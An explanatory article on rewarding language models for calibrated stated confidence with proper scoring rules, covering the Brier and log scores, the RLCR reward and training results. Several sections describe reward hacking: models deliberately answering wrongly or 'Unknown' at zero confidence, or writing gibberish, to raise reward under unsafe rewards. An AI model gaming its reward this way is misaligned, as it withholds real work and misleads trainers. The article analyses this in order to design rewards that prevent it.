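# Training language models to state calibrated confidence with proper-scoring-rule rewards

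## Why does rewarding only correct answers leave confidence unreliable, and what does a proper scoring rule change?

A language model can state its confidence by writing a probability next to an answer, for example "Canberra, 95%". The probability helps a reader only if it matches how often answers with that probability are right, so about 95 in 100 of the answers marked 95% should be correct.

Training with proper-scoring-rule rewards aims to make models state calibrated confidence. It modifies reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually the score depends only on whether the answer is right. The modified version also scores the stated confidence, using formulas that come from the evaluation of weather forecasts and date back to a 1950 proposal by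 the meteorologist Glenn Brier.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable questions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. For a math problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one; for a coding task, it runs tests. The usual reward, here called the correctness-only reward, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

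The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from the paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO then makes the responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

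If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026) analyze this case in detail in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and proposes a variant without the division.

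### Guessing is free, and the stated number does not count

A model that is asked for an obscure person's birthday and has no information about it gets a reward of 0 if it writes "I don't know". If it writes a random date instead, it gets 1 about once in 365 tries and 0 otherwise, so guessing has the higher expected reward.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove in general that if "I don't know" always scores 0, giving an answer with any chance of being correct beats abstaining. They write about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward with the same values. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make this argument directly about RLVR.

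The reward also ignores stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, whether the model states 5%, 50% or 99% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, therefore class the correctness-only reward as satisfying only a weak form of the propriety condition defined below, because every stated confidence, including the accurate one, earns the maximum expected reward.

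A reward that does not depend on the model's stated confidence does not, on average, push that confidence up or down, so it does not by itself imply that the model will become overconfident. But if the stated confidence is miscalibrated at the start, or becomes so as the model's accuracy changes, nothing in the reward corrects it. In practice the error tends toward overconfidence, but this is an empirical finding.

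An old way to discourage guessing is to deduct points for errors. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" scores 0, then answering with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. The penalty removes the incentive to guess when confidence is low, but it measures confidence only crudely, because the decision to answer shows only which side of the threshold the model's estimate falls on. Under a penalty of 3, an answer with a 76% chance of being right looks the same as one with a 99% chance. To get a usable confidence estimate, the model has to state a number, and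 the reward has to depend on that number.

### Calibration and discrimination

What should such a reward favor? Good confidence has two separate properties, and it is easy to have one without the other.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician A. P. Dawid, explain this with a rain forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is calibrated but does not discriminate, because the forecast is the same on rainy days and dry ones.

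The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten bins), take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. Zero is the best value. (It does not guarantee perfect calibration, since overconfidence and underconfidence inside the same bin cancel out.)

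The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The Brier score for a single answer is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. The score for a set of answers is the average of their individual scores, and lower is better.

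Now suppose a model has answered ten questions and got six right. Here are three ways it could have stated its confidence in those same ten answers:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 on five (four right), 0.4 on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 on the six right answers, 0.98 on the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

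The top row shows the umbrella problem again. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The middle row is just as well calibrated, since four of the five answers given 0.8 are right and two of the five given 0.4 are right, but its confidences also carry some information about which answers to trust. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

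The bottom row shows the opposite failure. The stated confidences rank the answers perfectly, but anyone who took them literally would trust four wrong answers almost completely.

Only the Brier score puts the middle row first. ECE cannot tell it from the top row, and AUROC prefers the bottom one.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Whether higher or lower scores are better is a matter of convention, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that recent work mostly treats the score as a penalty. A training reward must be higher for better forecasts,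 so the Brier score, where lower is better, enters the reward with a minus sign.

That the Brier score is strictly proper takes three lines to show. Let p be the true chance that the answer is correct and q the confidence the model states. With probability p the answer is correct and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it is incorrect and the penalty is q². So the expected penalty is

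p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. One is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list alongside the Brier score. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When the true chance p is 0.7, this equals 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as the stated confidence q rises. A model trained on this penalty would minimize it by stating 100% confidence in every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and 0% in the rest. Squaring the difference moves the optimum to the true chance.

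The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the penalty that remains even when the stated confidence is perfectly accurate, and it is why the Brier score separated the top two rows of the table. Stating 0.6 for every answer gives a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the answers are split into groups with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.24, which average 0.20. Both sets of numbers are calibrated, but the finer one leaves less uncertainty. So for a given set of answers, a proper score rewards a model both for removing miscalibration and for telling its good answers from its bad ones.

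The other rule in wide use is the log score: the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be true. That is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for an incorrect one, with higher values better. It is strictly proper too. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting the derivative p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) to zero gives q = p. Forecasting platforms use both rules; according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, Metaculus works with the log score, for instance. The two part ways at the extremes. This is what an incorrect answer costs under each, with the log score turned into a penalty for comparison:

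| Confidence stated for an incorrect answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The same is true of a correct answer given with confidence near 0. The Brier penalty is at most 1, but the log penalty is unbounded, so under the log rule a single confident mistake can outweigh many good answers.

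The log score is also far more sensitive than the Brier score to small errors near certainty. Stating 0.99 when the true chance is 0.999 adds about 0.0067 to the expected log penalty, roughly forty times what an error of the same size adds around 0.5. Under the Brier score, both errors add the same penalty, because it depends only on the gap q − p. The log score is therefore more useful when the difference between one error in a hundred and one in a thousand matters, since the Brier score barely penalizes confusing the two. But the log score's unbounded penalty is awkward to train on, and Tan and colleagues describe a training method that clips the score for its reward.

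Both rules fit easily into reinforcement learning because each can score a single response once its outcome is known. ECE is defined only over a batch of answers, so it can't directly score a single one. The two rules also let GRPO learn from groups of answers that are all correct. Eight correct answers to the same question get identical rewards under the correctness-only reward, but adding a Brier term makes their rewards differ whenever their stated confidences do.

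### What the "true chance" of being correct means

All of this depends on p, the probability that the answer is correct. Once a model has written "Canberra", the answer is either right or wrong, so the objective probability is 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but add that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which it is.

A model can be uncertain because it lacks information, as with the obscure birthday, or because it lacks computing power. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second case with a request to decrypt a coded message. The correct answer is fixed, and the coded text may fully determine it, but no feasible amount of computation will recover it. A model that guesses the message should give its guess a very low probability, even though someone with unlimited computing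 power would know whether the guess was right.

So p is best understood as the share of correct answers among all those that look equally likely to be right, given the information the model has. It depends on both the question and the model. In the table above, p is 0.6 for a model that cannot distinguish among its ten answers. For a model that can sort them into two groups, p is 0.8 for one group and 0.4 for the other.

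Wang and colleagues estimate p for a question by sampling 50 responses from the model and calculating the share that are correct. This gives the chance of success before the model has produced any particular answer. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the estimate is 0.6, but a model that can detect a visible slip in its written reasoning should state less than 0.6 on that attempt and more than 0.6 on a clean one. Proper scoring rules allow for this without adjustment because the person running the training never has to supply p. The checker marks each answer 1 or 0, and over many answers the confidence that scores best is the frequency of 1s among the cases the model treats alike.

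## How can one reward favour both right answers and honest confidence?

A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts, whereas a weather forecaster can't control the weather. If the reward is only a proper scoring rule, the model can therefore get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. Replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence also gets the best score if the checker counts that reply as wrong.

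Suppose the model's best attempt at a question has a 0.4 chance of being right, and the model honestly states 0.4. Here is the expected reward for that attempt under four rewards, next to the reward for a deliberate error at zero confidence ("correctness" is the correctness-only reward):

| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier penalty, nothing else | −0.24 | 0 |
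| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | +0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.08 | 0 |
| Correctness plus the log score | −0.27 | 0 |

Only correctness minus the plain Brier penalty makes the attempt worthwhile. Adding a point for a right answer helps in the other cases too, but not enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

One option is to prevent the model from choosing its answer to raise its confidence score. Rewarding Doubt does this by fixing the answer before training the confidence, while some methods for confidence expressed in prose score a reader's forecast instead. But a developer who wants the same training to improve both answers and confidence needs a reward that the model can't exploit through its choice of answer.

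### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%, while a wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% and −0.01 at 10%.

Let p again be the true chance that the answer is right and q the stated confidence. The correctness part is worth p on average, and the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². So the expected reward is

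p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the best stated confidence q is p, the answer's chance of being correct, just as with the Brier score alone. A model that honestly reports q = p earns p² on average, which grows with p. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.09 on average, while one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. A deliberate error reported with zero confidence earns 0, less than the average reward for any answer that has a real chance. Damani and colleagues prove both results in one theorem: calibrated confidence maximizes the expected reward for each answer, and among calibrated answers, the one most likely to be correct earns the most on average.

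The theorem compares only options where the model states its confidence honestly, but a model may not do this at the start of training. The expected reward can be written as q(2p − q), where q is the stated confidence and p is the true chance of being right, so it is negative whenever q is more than twice p. A badly overconfident model would therefore gain by giving up, though it would gain more by keeping its attempt and lowering its stated confidence.

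RLCR also gives a model little incentive to attempt a question when its chance of being right is small. An attempt with a 5% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.05 when only correctness counts, but 0.0025 under RLCR.

### Which other rewards are safe?

Write f(q) for the reward that a right answer earns at confidence q, and g(q) for the reward that a wrong answer earns. Suppose the pair is proper, so that honest confidence is the best choice. An honest model with chance p then expects

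G(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

If the model is never to gain by making its answers worse, G must never fall as p rises. The slope of G is f(p) − g(p), because a slightly higher p moves some probability from g to f. The rise in p also changes the confidence that an honest model states, but this has no first-order effect on G, because q = p is already the best choice.

In a proper pair, f never falls and g never rises as confidence q increases, so the gap between them is narrowest near zero confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that it is therefore enough to check that, as q approaches 0, the reward for a right answer, f, is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one, g.

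For a Brier penalty with weight k, f approaches 1 − k and g approaches 0 as stated confidence approaches 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1. With k = 2, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%, so giving up gives a higher expected reward on those questions.

The log score does worse. As the stated confidence q approaches 0, the reward for a right answer, 1 + ln q, falls without limit, while the reward for a wrong answer approaches 0. A model therefore earns more on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. A smaller weight on the log score narrows this range, but no positive weight removes it.

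A model can also gain by giving up only some of the time. If the reward is correctness plus the log score, a model with a 40% chance of being right could answer seriously one time in four, write gibberish the other three times, and state 10% confidence every time. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, and its expected reward would rise from −0.27 to −0.23.

Damani and colleagues use the log score as their example of a proper rule that fails, and note that their theorem extends to bounded proper scores. It is tempting to conclude that the score has to be bounded. It doesn't. Take the pair

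f(q) = q, g(q) = q + ln(1 − q).

The pair is proper, even though the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. The reward is also safe, because the gap f − g equals −ln(1 − q), which is 0 at zero confidence and positive everywhere else. Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid because it behaves like half the RLCR reward at low confidence and like the log score at high confidence. The log score fails because it gives an unlimited penalty to right answers stated with very low confidence. The hybrid's unlimited penalty falls on confident errors, where it only increases the incentive to be right.

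### From abstention thresholds to confidence scores

Deducting points for errors, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, also leads to the same rewards. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model directly on this scheme. They drew a random threshold t for each math problem, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. But the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They attribute this failure to noisy training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since a wrong answer at t = 0.99 loses 99 points.

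Their alternative was to leave the threshold out of the prompt and have the model state a confidence q. The reward then covers every threshold at once. At thresholds up to q the response counts as an answer, and at thresholds above q it counts as an abstention and earns 0. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, adding up the results gives

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt, g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

This rewards honesty because only stating the true chance of being correct gives the right decision at every threshold. If that chance is 0.6 and the model states 0.8, the response counts as an answer at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, where abstaining would be better. Stating 0.4 makes it count as an abstention at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, where answering would be better. The same reasoning applies for any weights that are positive everywhere. The reward is also safe, because f and g both start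 from 0.

The choice of weights produces the rewards described above:

- With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2q − q², which is the same as 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². This is the RLCR reward.
- With w(t) = 1, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). This is the unbounded hybrid.

Wu and colleagues derive the RLCR reward by rescaling the payoffs so that a right answer always earns 1 and a wrong one −1, then treating all thresholds as equally likely. The rescaling multiplies the original payoffs by 2(1 − t) and adds a constant that averages to zero across thresholds, so the equivalent weight on the original payoffs is w(t) = 2(1 − t) rather than w(t) = 1.

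The log score corresponds to w(t) = 1/t, which puts infinite total weight on thresholds near zero. Wu and colleagues make it usable by cutting off the thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a log score with clipped confidence and a reduced weight.

Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every safe reward is a weighted sum over thresholds of this kind, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The amount for a right answer must be at least as large as the amount for a wrong one. The correctness-only reward, for example, puts zero weight on every threshold and gives one point for a right answer.

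### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested the theory on three small open models. Their fullest results are for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained separately with each reward on four sets of questions. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain math problems. HotpotQA supplies ten texts with each question, two of them relevant. HotpotQA-Modified leaves out two of the ten. On its easy questions both relevant texts remain, on medium questions one does, and on hard questions the model has to answer from memory. Accuracy after training was as follows:

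| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.674 | 0.424 | 0.627 | 0.210 |
| Brier score alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RLCR | 0.668 | 0.406 | 0.632 | 0.203 |
| Correctness, doubled Brier penalty | 0.671 | 0.000 | 0.530 | 0.096 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.634 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Correctness plus log score at weight 0.19 | 0.666 | 0.433 | 0.627 | 0.209 |
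| Brier-log hybrid | 0.668 | 0.264 | 0.611 | 0.192 |

Training on the log score alone also drove accuracy to nearly zero. Both models were still very well calibrated. On BigMath, the model trained on the Brier score alone had an ECE of 0.005 because it stated near-zero confidence and was almost always wrong. Ranking the models by ECE, or even by Brier score, would have put it ahead of every model that could do math.

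On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits a reward that favors giving up when the chance of being correct is below 50%. Tan and colleagues illustrate the pattern with three questions from the last training step. On one, all eight responses named the same company with a confidence of 60 or 70. On another, two responses offered an answer at 60 and 70, while six gave up with replies such as "Unknown" at 0. On the third, all eight gave up.

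The theory identifies the rewards under which a model can gain by giving up, but it doesn't predict whether the model will learn to do so in a particular training run. On BigMath, the doubled penalty did little harm even on the hardest third of the problems, where accuracy was 0.319, against 0.323 with the correctness-only reward. The model's average chance of success on those problems was well below 50%, so giving up would have increased its reward, but it mostly kept trying. On DeepMath-103K, the same reward destroyed accuracy, even on easy problems that the correctness-only model got right 53% of the time. With Gemma 4, another of the three models, correctness plus log score did no damage on HotpotQA-Modified and the doubled Brier penalty did a lot, although the log score should be riskier. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. A successful run with an unsafe reward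 is therefore weak evidence that the reward will work on other data.

The log score at weight 0.19 was safe in practice because the training program converted each confidence from 0 to 100 into a probability no lower than 1/202. At that weight (exactly 1/ln 202), giving up increases the reward only below 1/203. The low weight was necessary too, since the full-weight log score used the same limits and still collapsed on DeepMath-103K. The clipped formula of Wu and colleagues sets the limit and the weight together, because its weight depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1/203, it matches the low-weight reward except for a constant.

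Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately with the RLCR reward and with their clipped log reward, and neither hurt accuracy much compared with a correctness-only reward. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a math competition, accuracy was 75.5% with the RLCR reward, 70.1% with the clipped log reward and 70.5% with the correctness-only reward. On the 2025 problems, the figures were 62.1%, 63.8% and 60.8%. The RLCR reward gave better discrimination than the clipped log reward in both years (in 2024, an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.894). But the two rewards were used with different training algorithms, so the difference in discrimination may not come from the reward formulas.

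Safe rewards can lose accuracy too. The hybrid reached an accuracy of 0.264 on DeepMath-103K, compared with 0.424 for the correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties on confident errors push an overconfident model towards its low-confidence responses. Those responses are less often right, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

RLCR has a milder effect. A Qwen 3 model trained with it on HotpotQA-Modified declined to answer about 25% of the hard questions, compared with 6% after correctness-only training and 27% before any training. Its accuracy on those questions was 0.189, compared with 0.213 after correctness-only training. This is what one would expect from a reward that gives almost nothing for long shots, because it doesn't encourage the model to decline more often and only weakly discourages it from declining.

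### Safe rewards can still lean

Two safe rewards can both be highest when the model states its confidence honestly, yet penalise errors in that confidence differently. Under RLCR, stating a confidence 0.2 above or below the true chance of being right lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, if the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to err on the low side.

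The threshold weights explain the difference. Compared with RLCR, the hybrid puts more weight on high thresholds, where errors are penalised heavily. Shifting weight towards low thresholds has the opposite effect, penalising overconfidence less than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues built a family of safe rewards that runs from the correctness-only reward at the overconfident end, through RLCR, to the hybrid at the underconfident end.

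On BigMath, the trained Qwen 2.5 models mostly followed this order. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points with the correctness-only reward, by 18 with a reward that strongly favors low thresholds, by 2 with RLCR and by less than 1 with the hybrid. The order does not always hold. On HotpotQA-Modified, the Qwen 3 model stayed overconfident by 15 points under RLCR and by 18 under the hybrid, even though the hybrid should lean towards underconfidence.

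Small differences like that one may come from variation between training runs. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 2.5 runs with three of the safe rewards, including RLCR, got stuck at a stated confidence of about 10 out of 100. In one example from the RLCR run, the model's written analysis expressed high confidence, as if 10 were the top of the scale. When Tan and colleagues repeated those runs from the same starting model, the problem mostly disappeared, and they used the repeated runs in their results.

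## How well does training on numerical confidence work, and what limits it?

Researchers have trained numerical confidence in two main ways. Some train only the stated confidence and leave the answer unchanged, while others train both together with a reward such as RLCR. *SaySelf* (2024), an early method by Xu and colleagues, used the Brier score as its reward. Damani and colleagues object that it rewards calibration alone, which invites confidence reward hacking. They make the same objection to Rewarding Doubt, but that method sets the answer before it trains the confidence.

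### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) splits each training attempt into two steps. The model first answers the question, then receives the question and its answer as input and writes a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score of that number, clipped to avoid an infinite penalty at 0 or 10, and it applies only to the text of the confidence. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward rather than with a group average.

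Training Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, reduced ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, though training could have changed it because the same weights produce the answers and the confidence. The untrained model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more, while the trained model used much more of the scale.

A simpler method, a trained probe, was about as well calibrated. The probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether an answer is right. Its ECE was 0.019, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. Rewarding Doubt separated right answers from wrong ones better (0.86 against 0.82), but the probe was clearly better calibrated on three of the four other models in the study. With Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe's ECE was again 0.019, against 0.148 for Rewarding Doubt. The comparison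 is loose because the two methods scored different sets of answers. On Qwen 2.5 3B, 25% of the answers scored by the probe were right, against 42% of those scored by Rewarding Doubt.

On unfamiliar questions, the probe was less well calibrated than Rewarding Doubt, whose own results were mixed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Rewarding Doubt cut ECE from 0.448 to 0.115, compared with 0.210 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, Rewarding Doubt barely changed ECE (0.282 before training and 0.293 after), and the probe's ECE was 0.482. AUROC after Rewarding Doubt was 0.66 on MedQA and 0.64 on CommonsenseQA. Both were better than the untrained model's near-chance scores but well below the 0.86 on trivia.

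### Training the answer and the confidence together

Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward applies to the whole response and includes a bonus for the correct format. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified, with 32 responses per question. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six out-of-distribution datasets, which contain kinds of questions absent from the training.

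One of the methods they compared it with was a classifier, a second copy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first one's answer is right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Out-of-distribution ECE | Out-of-distribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
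| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness only, plus probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model, which was never trained to state a confidence, is a weak baseline. On HotpotQA, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.5, the same scores it would have got by stating 100% for every answer. The classifier is a stronger baseline. RLCR beat it only slightly on HotpotQA, and more clearly on out-of-distribution discrimination, without needing a second large model.

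Much of RLCR's gain on HotpotQA comes from lower confidence overall. Its Brier score was 0.21, down from 0.37 for the correctness-only model. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% every time would score about 0.24, so telling good answers from bad ones accounts for the smaller part of the improvement.

After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness-only model. The classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR, at 0.78 compared with 0.67. Accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness-only reward.

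The uncertainty analyses that RLCR produced on math problems were generic and seldom pointed to a particular step. Damani and colleagues therefore trained the model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate 500 examples with analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. AUROC on math rose to 0.78, matching the classifier. But out-of-distribution accuracy fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% with plain RLCR, possibly because the imitation stage made the model forget other skills.

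When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the written analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses became less than half as long. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. However, the researchers removed the analysis only after training, and a model trained without one might do better or worse.

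Calibrated confidence can also improve accuracy. The usual way to combine several responses to a question is to take the most common answer. Damani and colleagues instead weighted each vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, than either plain voting or picking the single most confident response. The confidences are still sometimes inconsistent. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. The totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on out-of-distribution questions.

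### Models start with too few confidence values

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model generates. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three recent open models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers also came with high confidence.

Training pushes the model towards a given confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right but states 0.95 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.4 in the remaining one. Stating 0.4 would earn a much better Brier reward on average. However, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no 0.4, and in those groups the algorithm has no difference in confidence to learn from. On average, the push towards 0.4 is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often.

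When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on math problems, the model gave few different confidence values per question throughout training. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model also adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Training did improve discrimination on the test sets, where AUROC averaged 0.82 on math, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

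Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised training before the reinforcement learning. Each response's target confidence is the average of its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate over 50 responses to the same question. If the success rate is 0.6, the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. These targets average 0.6 across the responses, so a model that can't tell right responses from wrong ones still does best by stating its true success rate. Wang and colleagues then pick equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low and middling confidences become common. The model learns to state confidence from every response but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

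| Method on Qwen3-8B | Math ECE | Math accuracy | Out-of-distribution ECE | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 64.2% | 0.515 | 43.9% |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 65.3% | 0.312 | 44.0% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 67.2% | 0.182 | 45.7% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 65.6% | 0.240 | 43.7% |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.143 | 67.6% | 0.189 | 45.6% |

The extra stage helped all five confidence-training methods in the study and, unlike the DeepSeek-R1 warm-up, did not reduce accuracy. RLCR had earlier reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, and Rewarding Doubt 0.023 on TriviaQA, but those test questions were similar to the training questions. Neither method came near those figures in the table. Even with CalibSFT, stated confidence on unfamiliar questions was off by about 18 percentage points on average.

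### GRPO can distort a proper score

GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, which can remove the incentive a proper scoring rule gives for stating honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed this by training Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Each response in a group stated a probability for the same event, and the log score graded all of them against the same outcome. The ECE was 0.292 with ordinary GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy was almost the same. In a simulation with known probabilities, ordinary GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest or highest value available.

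Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the responses all state something close to 0.7. If the event happens, small differences between the forecasts change the score a little. If it doesn't, the same differences change the score more than twice as much (the standard deviations are in the ratio 3 to 7, under both the log and the Brier score). Dividing by the standard deviation evens this out, and so shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that in large groups the training then aims at a distorted target, in which each outcome's probability is divided by its standard deviation and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Here that gives

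(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.84.

Once the forecasts gather around 0.84, the same formula gives 0.93, and so on towards certainty.

AlphaBet trains a model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search the news and forecast real events at several dates before the outcome is known. Ye and colleagues left out the division, and in paired runs, putting it back worsened both the Brier and the log score with little effect on accuracy. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can in theory either flatten or sharpen a forecast, but in their runs it sharpened forecasts.

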